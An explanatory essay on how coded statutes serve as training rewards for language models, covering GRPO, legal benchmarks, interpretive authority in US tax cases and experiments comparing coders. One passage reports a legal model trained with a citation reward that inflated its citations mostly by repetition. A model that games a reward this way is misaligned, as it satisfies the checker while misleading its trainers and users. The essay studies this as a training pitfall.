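# Whose reading of a statute an AI model learns when coded law supplies the reward

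## How a coded statute becomes a training reward

A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. Programmers can rewrite parts of many statutes as computer programs, because tax brackets, benefit entitlements and filing deadlines all turn facts about a person into a number, a date or a yes or no. Such a program, called an *encoding*, computes the legal result from the facts someone enters. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) traces the practice to projects of the 1980s in the United Kingdom and Canada. Those projects used Prolog, a language in which a program consists of rules and facts and the computer searches for a proof.

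Researchers have recently also used encodings to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Trainers can improve a model at a task by scoring its answers, and an encoding can score many legal answers without a lawyer. This raises little difficulty where the law is clear, but courts, agencies and lawyers often defend different *readings*, or interpretations, of the same words. Because a program has to return one result, whoever wrote it chose a reading, and the model's score depends on that choice.

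### From rule to program

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, took sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, simplified them, and built a test collection called SARA around them. One of its rules, section 1(c)(2), sets the tax at "$3,315, plus 28% of the excess over $22,100" for a taxable income over $22,100 but not over $53,500. In pseudocode:

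```
function tax_1c2(taxable_income):
    if taxable_income > 22100 and taxable_income <= 53500:
        return 3315 + 0.28 * (taxable_income - 22100)
    else:
        return "bracket does not apply"
```

Suppose Alice has a taxable income of $30,000. The excess over $22,100 is $7,900, 28% of that is $2,212, and the program returns $5,527.

The full SARA encoding does the same on a larger scale. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote a Prolog rule for each subsection and a vocabulary of 61 terms for stating facts, such as a marriage, a payment or a place of residence. "How much tax does Alice have to pay in 2017?" becomes a query whose answer is a dollar amount. The encoding gets every case in the collection right, but they built it to do so, and they say the same statutes could be represented in other ways. SARA is also about as easy as coded law gets because, according to Jurayj and colleagues,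 its makers edited the sections to be self-contained and unambiguous.

When a trainer stores the encoding's result as the correct answer, that result becomes the *gold answer*. A *verifier* is a program that scores a model's output, here by comparing it with the gold answer. The simplest score is a *pass/fail reward*, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines as 1 if the output is equivalent to the gold answer and 0 otherwise.

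### One training step

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model samples answers and the trainer adjusts it towards those that a verifier scores highly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains a single step plainly using a maths problem, which Alice's case can replace here.

The trainer puts her question to the model eight times. The model samples its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ. Say two of them end in $5,527 and six go wrong somewhere, for instance by taking 28% of the whole income. The verifier returns two ones and six zeros. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then gives each answer an *advantage*:

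$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{\text{reward}_i - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage slightly more probable and the others slightly less, then moves on to the next question. In *DeepSeekMath*, a second, trained model produced the scores. RLVR replaces that model with a checking program.

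The formula uses only the scores and does not refer to the law. "GRPO does not decide truth by itself," Bay and Yearick write. If the stored gold answer for Alice had been different, the same eight attempts would have produced different advantages and trained the model differently.

If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the step changes nothing. For an answer that the model gives with probability *p*, a group of *G* samples is unanimous with probability *p*^G + (1−*p*)^G. Suppose the verifier rewards a reading that the model adopts 5% of the time. With eight samples, about two groups in three won't contain that reading, so there will be nothing to reward. When the reading appears once among eight, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1.73 in the earlier example. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this boost for rare successes, and the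 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it among the method's biases. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on real legal rules. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, the text of the rules and the facts of a case, and had it write its own Prolog program. They sampled five programs per question and ran each for up to 20 seconds. A program scored 1 if its printed output matched the gold answer and 0 if it ran but got the answer wrong. A program that failed to run could still score up to 0.2, in proportion to how many of its predicates (the named conditions and relations in the code) it shared with a reference program. This partial credit rewards resemblance to one particular encoding even when the code doesn't work. The training used Dr. GRPO, and its results were modest.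 On the hardest tax calculations, accuracy stayed below 10% whatever combination of methods the researchers tried.

When training works, the model learns what the verifier rewards, which can differ from what its designers wanted. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run with an added reward for citing statutes that really exist. Citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46, but much of the rise was repetition, since mentions of each distinct correct and relevant statute went from 1.21 to 4.87. Other legal projects use a language model as the judge, as *Unilaw-R1* (2025) does for the legal validity of an argument. It is harder to tell whose reading a model judge rewards than whose reading an encoding rewards, because one can inspect the encoding directly.

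### Why a coder has to choose

Sometimes the grammar of a rule is ambiguous. Take an invented one: "Students and apprentices under 25 pay half fare." A student of 30 boards the bus. Does the age limit apply to her, or only to apprentices? The coder has two candidates:

```
A:  (student or apprentice) and age < 25
B:  student or (apprentice and age < 25)
```

She pays full fare under A and half fare under B. The drafter of an English sentence can leave this open without noticing, but a programmer has to choose. A programmer who forgets the brackets still makes a choice, usually B, because most programming languages group "and" before "or".

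Vague terms are a different problem, since the grammar around them may be clear. The standard example, a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958). In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, he argued that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases". A car belongs to the core, while bicycles, roller skates and toy cars belong to the penumbra. Whoever classifies the penumbral cases makes a decision that is "not dictated to him", because deduction from the rule will not settle it. An encoding needs the condition *is a vehicle* to be true or false, so the coder can either write a list of vehicles or leave the condition as an input for the user to fill in. For a training set, leaving it as an input only postpones the choice, because someone has to enter "vehicle: yes"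 for the roller skates before there is a gold answer.

Hart's core may be less secure than he thought. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells Lon Fuller's reply to him, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, yet it seems doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded, in Schauer's summary, that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If that is right, coders make choices even in lines that look mechanical. Heydari and Leowald (2026) are more optimistic in *Closing the Loop*. They hold that deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules plausibly leave no room for competing interpretations, and that every court decision on a debatable case moves some of the penumbra into the core.

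A rule can also have a gap, where its words are clear but do not cover the case. For example, a one-month period that starts from 31 January would end on 31 February, which does not exist. Heydari and Leowald cite a clause in the German Civil Code that ends such a period on the last day of the month. Without such a clause, the coder has to choose between the end of February and a day in early March. SARA's sections also left a gap by using the term *gross income* without defining it, and the coders took it to mean the sum of all income and payments that a person receives.

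Legal sources can also conflict. In 1992 a US federal appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel". In a later case about a dredge, the court treated that precedent as settling the matter. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel. A coder in 2004 could have followed the appeals court's precedent or read "vessel" as the Supreme Court later did. An encoding that followed the precedent was defensible until the 2005 decision made it wrong, even though the code had not changed.

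### Mistakes, choices and the specification gap

None of these choices is a bug. A bug would be to write the tax bracket as 3315 + 0.28 × *taxable_income*, forgetting to subtract the $22,100. Alice would then owe $11,715. No lawyer would defend that figure, and any careful colleague could correct it without special authority. But whoever changes the fare rule from B to A takes a side. A workable test for telling a choice from a bug is whether a qualified lawyer who knows the facts would defend the encoded result from the text or another legal source. The test is imprecise in borderline cases, since lawyers will defend a good deal for a client, but it identifies the $11,715 as a bug and the half fare as a choice.

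A *specification gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what its encoding computes. Heydari and Leowald, who propose a coded-law checker as a training reward, concede that if the program contains the wrong rule, the checker will confirm a wrong conclusion. The term covers both mistakes and choices in the encoding because the reward does not distinguish between them. A verifier compares the model's output with a gold answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match, whether the gold answer is $11,715 or half fare.

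The two do differ in how anyone could detect or measure them. Alice's overcharge is $6,188, and a check against a textbook example would probably expose it. Heydari and Leowald recommend such checks, along with machine-generated test cases and expert review of the code side by side with the statute. For the student of 30, there is no agreed fare to compare with the program's answer, and a test taken from a legal commentary would include the commentator's own reading. This is a *contested question*, one where courts, agencies or qualified lawyers defend different readings and no binding decision has settled the matter. On such a question, the encoding computes a definite answer where the law does not yet have one. The encoding differs from the law even if a court later adopts the coder's reading, because until then the program leaves out the doubt.

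Heydari and Leowald answer that existing AI systems are worse off, since they must also find and interpret the right rule, and they invent authorities and miscalculate. This is a fair point about a system that answers one question at a time. In training, however, the same encoded reading can grade thousands of answers, and its errors all skew the grades in the same direction.

Three claims about such training are worth testing, since the mechanism makes them plausible but doesn't prove them. The first is that training fixes one reading. With B as the gold answer, every sampled response that charges the student full fare, however well argued, gets a negative advantage as long as another response in its group passes. Only experiments can show whether the model then keeps to B when the question is reworded or after someone corrects the encoding.

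Another claim is that training suppresses *flagging*, which means telling the user that a question is contested and naming the competing readings. A pass/fail reward gives no credit for flagging. On the yes/no tax questions in *DeonticBench*, the final output had to be exactly one of two labels, so a response of "lawyers disagree" would fail. But a verifier that checks only the final line would pass a response that discussed the dispute and then gave the gold answer. The reward would be the same with or without the discussion, so training could make the model flag disputes more or less often.

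The remaining claim is about *interpretive authority*, the recognised power to decide which reading of a law binds others. Coding a statute doesn't give the coder this power, but if many people rely on a model that learned from the code, the coder's reading may determine what they pay and claim before any court considers the question. Textbook writers and tax software developers have long had this kind of influence. Whether a trained model adds to that influence depends partly on who holds interpretive authority now.

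## Who has authority to say what a statute means

In the United States, the courts decide what a federal statute means, and the Supreme Court's reading binds all other courts. Congress can amend the statute if it dislikes the result. But the Supreme Court takes few tax cases, so a coder encoding a section of the Internal Revenue Code will usually find no Supreme Court ruling on the difficult words. The coder will find the text, perhaps a regulation, a form with its instructions, and some lower-court rulings that may conflict. These sources differ in legal weight, and several bind only some people.

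### What binds whom

| Source | Whom it binds | What can displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the statute | Everyone, as the courts read it | An amendment, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional |
| Supreme Court ruling on the text | All courts, agencies and taxpayers | A later Supreme Court ruling, or an amendment |
| Appeals court ruling | Trial courts in its own region, and its own later panels | The Supreme Court, the same court sitting in full, or an amendment |
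| Regulation made under a power from Congress | The agency and the public, nationwide | A court that finds it unlawful, or a new regulation |
| Agency guidance (forms, instructions, manuals, notices) | Usually nobody outside the agency | The agency, at any time |

Most federal appeals courts hear cases from a group of states called a circuit. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the Ninth covers California and other western states. Neither has to follow the other's decisions. If they read the same federal statute differently, the disagreement is called a *circuit split*, and the statute has different effects in different states until the Supreme Court or Congress resolves it.

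The US Tax Court hears disputes from the whole country, but appeals normally go to the circuit where the taxpayer lives. Under the *Golsen* rule, as the accounting firm EisnerAmper explains, the Tax Court must follow an appeals court's reading only in cases that would go to that court on appeal. In other cases, it can keep its own reading.

Courts disagree about how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, may collect the penalty in section 6038(b) of the Code. A taxpayer who controls a foreign business and fails to report it faces a penalty of $10,000 for each year of the failure, but Congress did not specify how the IRS may collect the money. The IRS could sue, or it could use *assessment*, in which it records the debt in its own books and can then freeze bank accounts or seize property without first going to court. The Tax Court held in 2024, with 16 of 17 judges joining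 the opinion, that the IRS has to sue. The appeals courts for the District of Columbia and the Second Circuit have held that it can assess.

Dvoretzky, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Application for Extension of Time*, asked the Supreme Court to extend the deadline for filing a petition to 23 November 2026, on behalf of a taxpayer with $50,000 in such penalties. By their account, the IRS can now assess these penalties in those two circuits but must sue for them everywhere else. They have reason to overstate the conflict because they want the Court to take the case, but this division of the country does follow from the *Golsen* rule.

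A program that gives one nationwide answer to "may the IRS assess this penalty?" will therefore be wrong for some taxpayers. If the coder adds the taxpayer's state as an input, the program can return the answer the Tax Court would apply there, without taking a side in the dispute. This works because the Tax Court has a position that covers every state where no appeals court has ruled. In many other splits, no court has a position that covers those states.

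### What the end of *Chevron* changed

From 1984 to 2024, the doctrine of *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* let agencies share some of the courts' authority to interpret statutes. A judge reviewing an agency's reading first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if another seemed better.

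The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. Chief Justice Roberts (2024) wrote for the majority that every statute has a "single, best meaning", which judges must find for themselves. He based this on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how courts review agencies. The opinion's central point is that courts may not defer to an agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous" (quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2024). Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called the decision "Hubris Squared" and objected that it put judges in the "commanding role" over regulation.

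Agencies still have considerable influence over how statutes are read. Congress can give an agency the power to define a particular term, and courts must respect that choice while checking that the agency stays within its power. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain precedents. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may also give an agency's reading as much weight as its reasoning merits. They look at how thoroughly the agency considered the matter and whether it has held the same view over time.

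The end of *Chevron* deference in 2024 changed little for an encoding built on guidance. The Supreme Court had largely confined *Chevron* in 2001 to rules that agencies make with the force of law, so it rarely covered form instructions or manuals. A coder who followed the instructions to a tax form was relying on a source that could only persuade a court, both before and after 2024.

Before *Loper Bright*, a coder could encode a Treasury regulation's definition of an ambiguous term knowing that a judge who preferred another reading would probably have to accept it. Now the coder has to ask whether Congress gave the Treasury power to define that term. Tax lawyers disagree about how often it did, since section 7805(a) of the Code grants a general power to make "all needful rules and regulations" and contains little about specific terms. Two lines of code may therefore look equally authoritative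 even though one rests on an express delegation and the other on a definition that a court could reject.

### Kelsen's two kinds of interpretation

In the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* (1960), the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen described a legal rule as a frame with room for several meanings. A court or agency that applies the rule picks one of them and issues a decision, for instance that a named person must pay a certain sum. Kelsen called this *authentic interpretation* and held that it makes law. In his view, the official's choice within the frame is an act of will, and it creates an obligation that the general rule alone did not fix.

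According to Kelsen, nobody else's interpretation has this effect. Citizens have to interpret a rule to obey it, but they risk a court reading it differently. Scholars can only set out the meanings the words allow. A lawyer may argue for just one of them, but Kelsen classed that as legal politics and objected when people presented it as legal science.

An encoding by a private company or a research group makes no law, however carefully its coders worked. It also does less than Kelsen asked of scholars, because it returns one result where a scholar would list several. It most resembles a lawyer's brief, which openly argues for one side, but a dollar figure from a program doesn't look like an argument.

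The same code can end up on the other side if an official acts on its output. When the IRS runs a program and assesses a tax on the strength of the result, the assessment is an official act with legal consequences, and the coder's reading is the one that the agency has applied. A court can still overturn it. But the code itself has no more authority than it had on the coder's laptop, since the authority comes from the official's legal power to assess. (Some people propose that governments should publish official encodings, which would change this analysis.)

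Kelsen's theory and *Loper Bright* have conflicting implications for gold answers on disputed questions. If every statute has a single best meaning, as Roberts held, a coder can be right about a disputed word years before any court reaches it, and the gold answer is a prediction that a court may confirm. For Kelsen, no reading inside the frame is the correct one until an official chooses, so a gold answer would be premature even if a court later agreed with it. American judges mostly write as Roberts does. Their disagreements on tax questions fit Kelsen's description rather better, but they don't refute Roberts, since judges can disagree about a question that has a right answer.

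Either theory can settle who may decide what a statute means, but it can't predict what a trained model will do or how many taxpayers will follow the model. Doctrine still provides a standard for judging experiments on such models, because it identifies which legal questions were open, in which states, and on what date.

### $50,000 or $2.72 million

The dispute in *Bittner v. United States* was over what counts as one violation. US residents and citizens with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them every year on a form called the FBAR. Alexandru Bittner, a citizen of Romania and the United States, filed his reports for 2007 to 2011 late, and the first versions left out many accounts. His corrected reports listed 61, 51, 53, 53 and 54 accounts, or 272 in total, according to Midpage's summary of the case. The government accepted the corrected reports as accurate and did not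 claim he had broken the law wilfully.

The Bank Secrecy Act caps the penalty for a non-wilful violation at $10,000. The IRS counted each account as a violation, so 272 violations brought the penalty to $2.72 million. Bittner argued that each defective annual report was one violation, so his five reports carried a maximum penalty of $50,000. Both figures appear in the Journal of Accountancy's *Supreme Court holds penalty is imposed per report not per account*.

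The government had a respectable textual argument. Congress let the maximum penalty for wilful violations depend on the balance in the unreported account. It also excused some non-wilful violations for reasonable cause if the person had properly reported the balance in the account. The government argued that because both clauses deal with individual accounts, the ordinary non-wilful penalty should too.

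Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, drew the opposite conclusion from the same clauses. He reasoned that Congress had shown it could tie a penalty to an account but had not done so in the clause that applied to Bittner. The law required a report, so failing to file a proper one was a single violation.

Judges disagreed on this at every level, including the Supreme Court. The trial court in Texas sided with Bittner in 2020. In March 2021 the Ninth Circuit adopted the per-report reading in another taxpayer's case, *United States v. Boyd*. The Fifth Circuit reversed Bittner's win that November and endorsed the IRS's per-account reading, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* recounts. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in June 2022 and ruled five to four for Bittner on 28 February 2023.

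In 2022, a coder could have defended any of these three encodings. Each computes the maximum penalty, because the government may charge up to $10,000 for a violation.

```
A:  ceiling = 10000 * defective_reports

B:  ceiling = 10000 * accounts_not_properly_reported

C:  if circuit == 9:    use A
    elif circuit == 5:  use B
    else:               no binding answer
```

With Bittner's facts, and with the same facts for taxpayers in two other states, they would have returned:

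| Encoding | Texas (Bittner) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, per report | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| B, per account | $2,720,000 | $2,720,000 | $2,720,000 |
| C, by circuit | $2,720,000 | $50,000 | No answer |

C followed precedent most closely. The Fifth Circuit's ruling bound the trial courts in Texas, so the question was arguably not contested there in 2022, although it plainly was nationally. Yet C returned a figure for Bittner that was more than 54 times the maximum the Supreme Court later allowed. A verifier that took its gold answers from C would have given a reward of 0 to a model that answered "$50,000" for him. Training would have pushed the model away from the reading that won, and more firmly if the coder had tracked the binding law of Texas more closely. Courts generally treat a Supreme Court ruling on a statute as stating what the statute meant all along,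 so the ruling applied to Bittner's old reports too.

A coder who followed the IRS's position would still have had to choose a reading, because the agency had taken more than one. Gorsuch pointed out that the government had told the public, in notices, letters and instructions, that a non-wilful failure to file the report could bring one penalty of up to $10,000. That guidance supports A. Under the IRS's internal manual, examiners were to seek one penalty per year in most cases but could seek one per account in others. In court, the government argued for B.

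Gorsuch, citing *Skidmore*, counted the inconsistency as one more reason to doubt the government's reading, but he did not treat the public guidance as binding. The decision came sixteen months before *Loper Bright*, and the guidance carried about as much weight then as it would now.

He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a penalty in favour of the person who would pay it. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined him in that part, according to Willamette Law Online's *Bittner v. United States* (2023). Encoding A now gives the right ceiling for foreign account reports, but a coder who generalised from *Bittner* and settled every ambiguous tax penalty in the taxpayer's favour would have the support of only two of the nine justices.

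### Who is a "limited partner"?

A current example concerns the tax that self-employed people pay to fund Social Security and Medicare. The rate in 2026 is 15.3% on income up to $184,500 and 2.9% above that, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Furthers Circuit Split By Affirming Functional Test*, and high earners pay a further 0.9%. Section 1402(a)(13) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts the share of a partnership's profits that belongs to a "limited partner, as such". Congress added this exemption in 1977 but did not define the term.

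In an ordinary limited partnership, the limited partners cannot lose more than they have put in, and traditionally they left others to run the business. State laws now let a person manage a firm full time and still hold the title of limited partner, which raises the question of whether the exemption depends on the title or the role. The three founders of Soroban Capital Partners, an investment firm, received roughly $141.5 million in profit shares over 2016 and 2017. At the 3.8% rate that applies to high incomes, the exemption would be worth about $5.4 million to them.

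Coders looking for guidance would have found a clear definition in the instructions to the partnership tax return, where from 1978 the IRS defined a limited partner as one whose liability for the firm's debts is limited. In 1997 the Treasury proposed a regulation that would, among other things, have denied the exemption to most partners who worked more than 500 hours a year in the business. The 500-hour limit would have been easy to encode, but the Treasury never made the regulation final. By the time of the recent cases, the IRS was arguing in court that only passive investors qualify for the exemption, and the Tax Court agreed in Soroban's case in 2023.

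Then the appeals courts took up the question. On 16 January the Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected the Tax Court's test in a case about Sirius Solutions, a Houston consulting firm, and held that limited liability under state law was enough to make someone a limited partner. On 12 August it withdrew that opinion. Its replacement, *K Alain v. CIR* (2026), defines a limited partner as one "who plays no significant role in managing or running a business". On 17 September the Second Circuit ruled against Soroban. Mondaq's *Limited In Name Only* reports that the court's test requires a limited partner to have limited liability and not to run, manage or control the business.

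A coder could thus have found official support for four readings within a single year. They give different results for some invented partners, all of whom have limited liability:

| Partner | Limited liability alone | Passive investor | No significant role | No management or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests and does nothing else | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Advises clients, has no say in management | Exempt | Taxed | Exempt | Exempt |
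| Also has one vote of nine on hiring | Exempt | Taxed | Unclear | Probably taxed |
| Runs the firm | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed | Taxed |

The second column takes "passive" strictly, as the Fifth Circuit did when it complained that the Tax Court's rule seemed to forbid "even the most minor involvement". The entry is "unclear" because the Fifth Circuit sent the case back without applying its test to Sirius's partners and gave little indication of what counts as significant. To encode the test, someone has to decide that for each partner and enter the answer as an input, which is the same difficulty Hart raised with roller skates.

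In *K Alain*, the majority wrote that it applied the "plain text", while Judge James Graves, dissenting, found that the text and structure clearly favoured passive investors only. The majority relied on a 1979 legal dictionary, but under that dictionary's definition limited partners "take no part in running business", which is stricter than the majority's "no significant role". The majority took the extra leeway from a 1959 case in which the court had suggested that a limited partner could be involved in lesser ways. A coder who used the same dictionary but didn't know that case would have written a different rule, and a competent lawyer could defend either one.

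*K Alain* also shows that agency guidance now settles little. The court cited *Loper Bright* for the principle that federal courts decide questions of law, and used it to set aside the Tax Court's precedents. It counted the IRS's decades of instructions against the agency, much as Gorsuch had done, but didn't adopt the definition in them. An encoding that followed the instructions would have matched the Fifth Circuit's first opinion in January and been wrong in both circuits by the end of September.

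Lawyers disagree about how deep the remaining conflict is. On 2 October, Lucero (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Forges Own Path In Limited Partner Tax Ruling* that practitioners see a split which the IRS, the Supreme Court or Congress will have to resolve. On 19 October, the law firm Nossaman (2026) was less sure in *The Second Circuit Opines On Self-Employment Taxes For “Limited Partners”* that the Supreme Court would see a split, because a partner who actively manages the firm may well lose under either test. Both views are consistent with the table, in which the two circuits agree about the partner who runs the firm and may differ about the one with a vote on hiring. A training set made up of founders and silent investors would therefore not include the cases on which they may differ.

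The First Circuit had yet to rule in a similar case, *Denham Capital Management*. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Affirms IRS Position* advises fund managers in states outside the Second and Fifth Circuits, such as Florida and Illinois, to ask their accountants whether the weight of authority still lets them claim the exemption. No appeals court ruling would stop the Tax Court from applying its own test to a partner in those states. But no precedent would bind an ordinary federal trial court if the partner paid the tax and sued there for a refund, so a coder would have to supply the gold answer for that partner.

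## Experiments in which different people coded the same law

Where no ruling settles a question, two careful coders could supply different gold answers. A few research groups have tested how much coders differ by giving several people the same legal text and comparing their programs.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to code parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. In the first week, each worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions that let people use copyrighted works without permission for purposes such as research, parody or news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they drafted a shared list of legal terms. Each then coded three other sections alone, which set out what copyright covers and what infringes it.

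The coders used Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. They defined *atoms*, statements that can be true or false ("is a person"), and combined them into if-then rules. For each pair of coders, Witt and colleagues counted the atoms that both had written and divided by the average number the two had written. They did the same for rules. They compared the code as submitted, then again after manually standardising tenses and capital letters, dropping words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

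| Average similarity | Week 1, as submitted | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2, as submitted | Week 2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 16.85% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

In the first week, one coder wrote 47 atoms and another wrote 106, with none in common. The clean-up raised the average overlap to almost 40% without changing anyone's reading of copyright law, so much of the initial gap came from differences in spelling and naming.

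In their introduction, Witt and colleagues credit manual and automated checks together with raising the similarity of "encoded rules" from 4.27% to 57.64%. Their results show that both figures are for atoms before the clean-up, and that the rise followed the meeting. Coders who have just agreed on a vocabulary can be expected to use it. The two weeks also covered different sections of the Act, so, as Witt and colleagues acknowledge, they can't be compared directly.

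The rules are a better guide to how the coders understood the Act, and even after the meeting and the clean-up, the coders had fewer than 40% of their rules in common on average. But comparing the text of the rules can exaggerate a legal disagreement, because a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two and the program will return the same results.

Other differences look harmless but may change the result. One provision gives the owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" certain rental rights. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another applied the right to all the works covered and added an overriding exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues treat both versions as technically sound, and they give the same result whenever someone has entered whether the work is a computer program. If nobody has, the first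 version seems to withhold the right, because in Turnip's logic a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. The second version grants the right until someone establishes the exception. The coders had apparently taken different positions, perhaps without noticing, on who has to prove whether the work is a computer program.

Some of the remaining differences were probably mistakes. Section 40(2) lists five matters that "shall" be considered in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. "Shall" normally imposes a duty in Australian law, but only two of the three coders wrote these matters as obligations, while the third wrote them as plain statements. One of the five matters is how substantial the copied part is, and only one coder included it in the code that Witt and colleagues print.

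It is harder to say whether one coder was wrong to combine "research or study" in a single atom, when another split the same words and their context into eight. Witt and colleagues prefer the finer version because an Australian court in 1990 considered research and study separately. But either purpose is enough for the exception, so the single atom gives the right result if the person entering the facts knows how courts understand both words.

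The coders also flagged vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment", by putting an asterisk in the atom's description and noting that a human would have to interpret the term. The description is for human readers and doesn't affect the program's result. As with Hart's roller skates, someone would still have to enter true or false to produce a gold answer, and the asterisk would be lost unless the trainer deliberately copied it into the training data.

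### Aiming at what a court would approve

Three coders can agree and all be wrong about the law, so Witt and colleagues recommend a further check, *legal alignment*, which aims to bring the code closer to the meaning that courts give the statute. The coder reads the provision on its own, then in context, which includes the rest of the Act, its definitions and permitted outside material such as court decisions. Next, the coder considers Parliament's purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, the coder applies the courts' standard presumptions about wording and about the reach of statutes. After these steps, the coder returns to the text, writes the program and tests it against decided cases.

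This procedure could have caught the missing duty in section 40(2). It might also have prevented some of the divergence, since Witt and colleagues told the three coders to leave case law out and consulted it themselves only afterwards. They tested the code against a small selection of cases and report no alignment score, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the procedure helps.

It can do less for a contested question, because no court has yet approved a meaning for the coder to match. The coder cannot ask a court for one in advance, because Australia's federal courts decide only disputes about an actual right, duty or liability. Witt and colleagues accept that an encoding remains "just one subjective interpretation of the law". On a contested question, a coder who follows all the steps produces a well-researched prediction of what a court would decide.

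### When the regulator's guide adds requirements

The Copyright Act coders worked from the statute alone, but *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that also used agency guidance. In 2021, three legally trained coders began encoding an Australian law on the design and distribution of financial products. Realta Logic, a company interested in automated compliance, paid for the work.

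The law requires the issuer of a financial product to make a "target market determination", a document describing the consumers the product is for. Under section 994B(8), it must be reasonable to conclude that a customer who buys the product would likely be in that market. The product must also be likely to suit the customer's likely objectives, financial situation and needs. The coders could turn these words into atoms, but a business using the program would still have to work out what "reasonable" and "likely" meant for its own product. There was little case law because the law was new. The definition of "target market" was also circular, since it pointed to a provision that relied on the term's ordinary meaning.

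The team turned to Regulatory Guide 274 (RG 274), in which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) explains how it reads the law. ASIC expects an issuer to explain the product's "key attributes" and to describe the market with "sufficient granularity", using "objective, tangible parameters". Section 994B(8) contains none of these requirements, and Australian courts have held that regulatory guidance has no legal effect.

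Suppose an issuer describes its market as "people who want steady growth and can accept some losses". An encoding of the section alone would leave someone to judge whether that description is good enough. An encoding that included RG 274 might reject it as too vague. A model trained with the second encoding's outputs as the correct answers would learn ASIC's expectations as if Parliament had enacted them.

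Burdon and colleagues report that the coders first coded what they could from a plain reading and kept a table of the clauses that this reading could not settle. The coders and the academics then gathered material on each ambiguity. Realta Logic decided how to resolve it, largely from the perspective of business compliance, and the coders wrote the decision into the program. A company that pays for such code has good reason to want it to satisfy the regulator, even where a court might require less.

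The three coders worked together on one encoding, so the project has no measure of agreement between them and is not a controlled comparison. It is useful as a record of how a team resolves ambiguities under commercial conditions.

Scholars disagree about what guided those decisions. Burdon and colleagues analyse them using three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, which favour technological solutions, the coherence of the law, or achieving policy goals. In a published reply, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor doubts that the mindsets add much. He argues that coders face the same problem as judges and scholars, who reach different results because they rank interpretive arguments differently, for instance by putting ordinary meaning ahead of purpose. Burdon and colleagues respond that coding for business compliance does not start from a purely legal choice of that kind, because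 coders must also weigh technical and regulatory considerations. Their procedure supports this, since a company made the final decisions. But Sartor's list of legal arguments would be more useful to someone checking the result, because a choice that none of those arguments supports would be hard to defend in court.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit should be easier to code than copyright or financial regulation. *Strict-ish liability*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, explains that speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver who voluntarily speeds is liable whatever the reason. Seemingly, a program only has to compare the car's speed with the limit.

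For their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of the speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers gave groups of them different instructions and told one group to follow "the letter of the law". Two of the researchers presented the paper at a Stanford conference in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

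The experiment measured how many tickets each program issued for the same drive. Practical Ethics reports that the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

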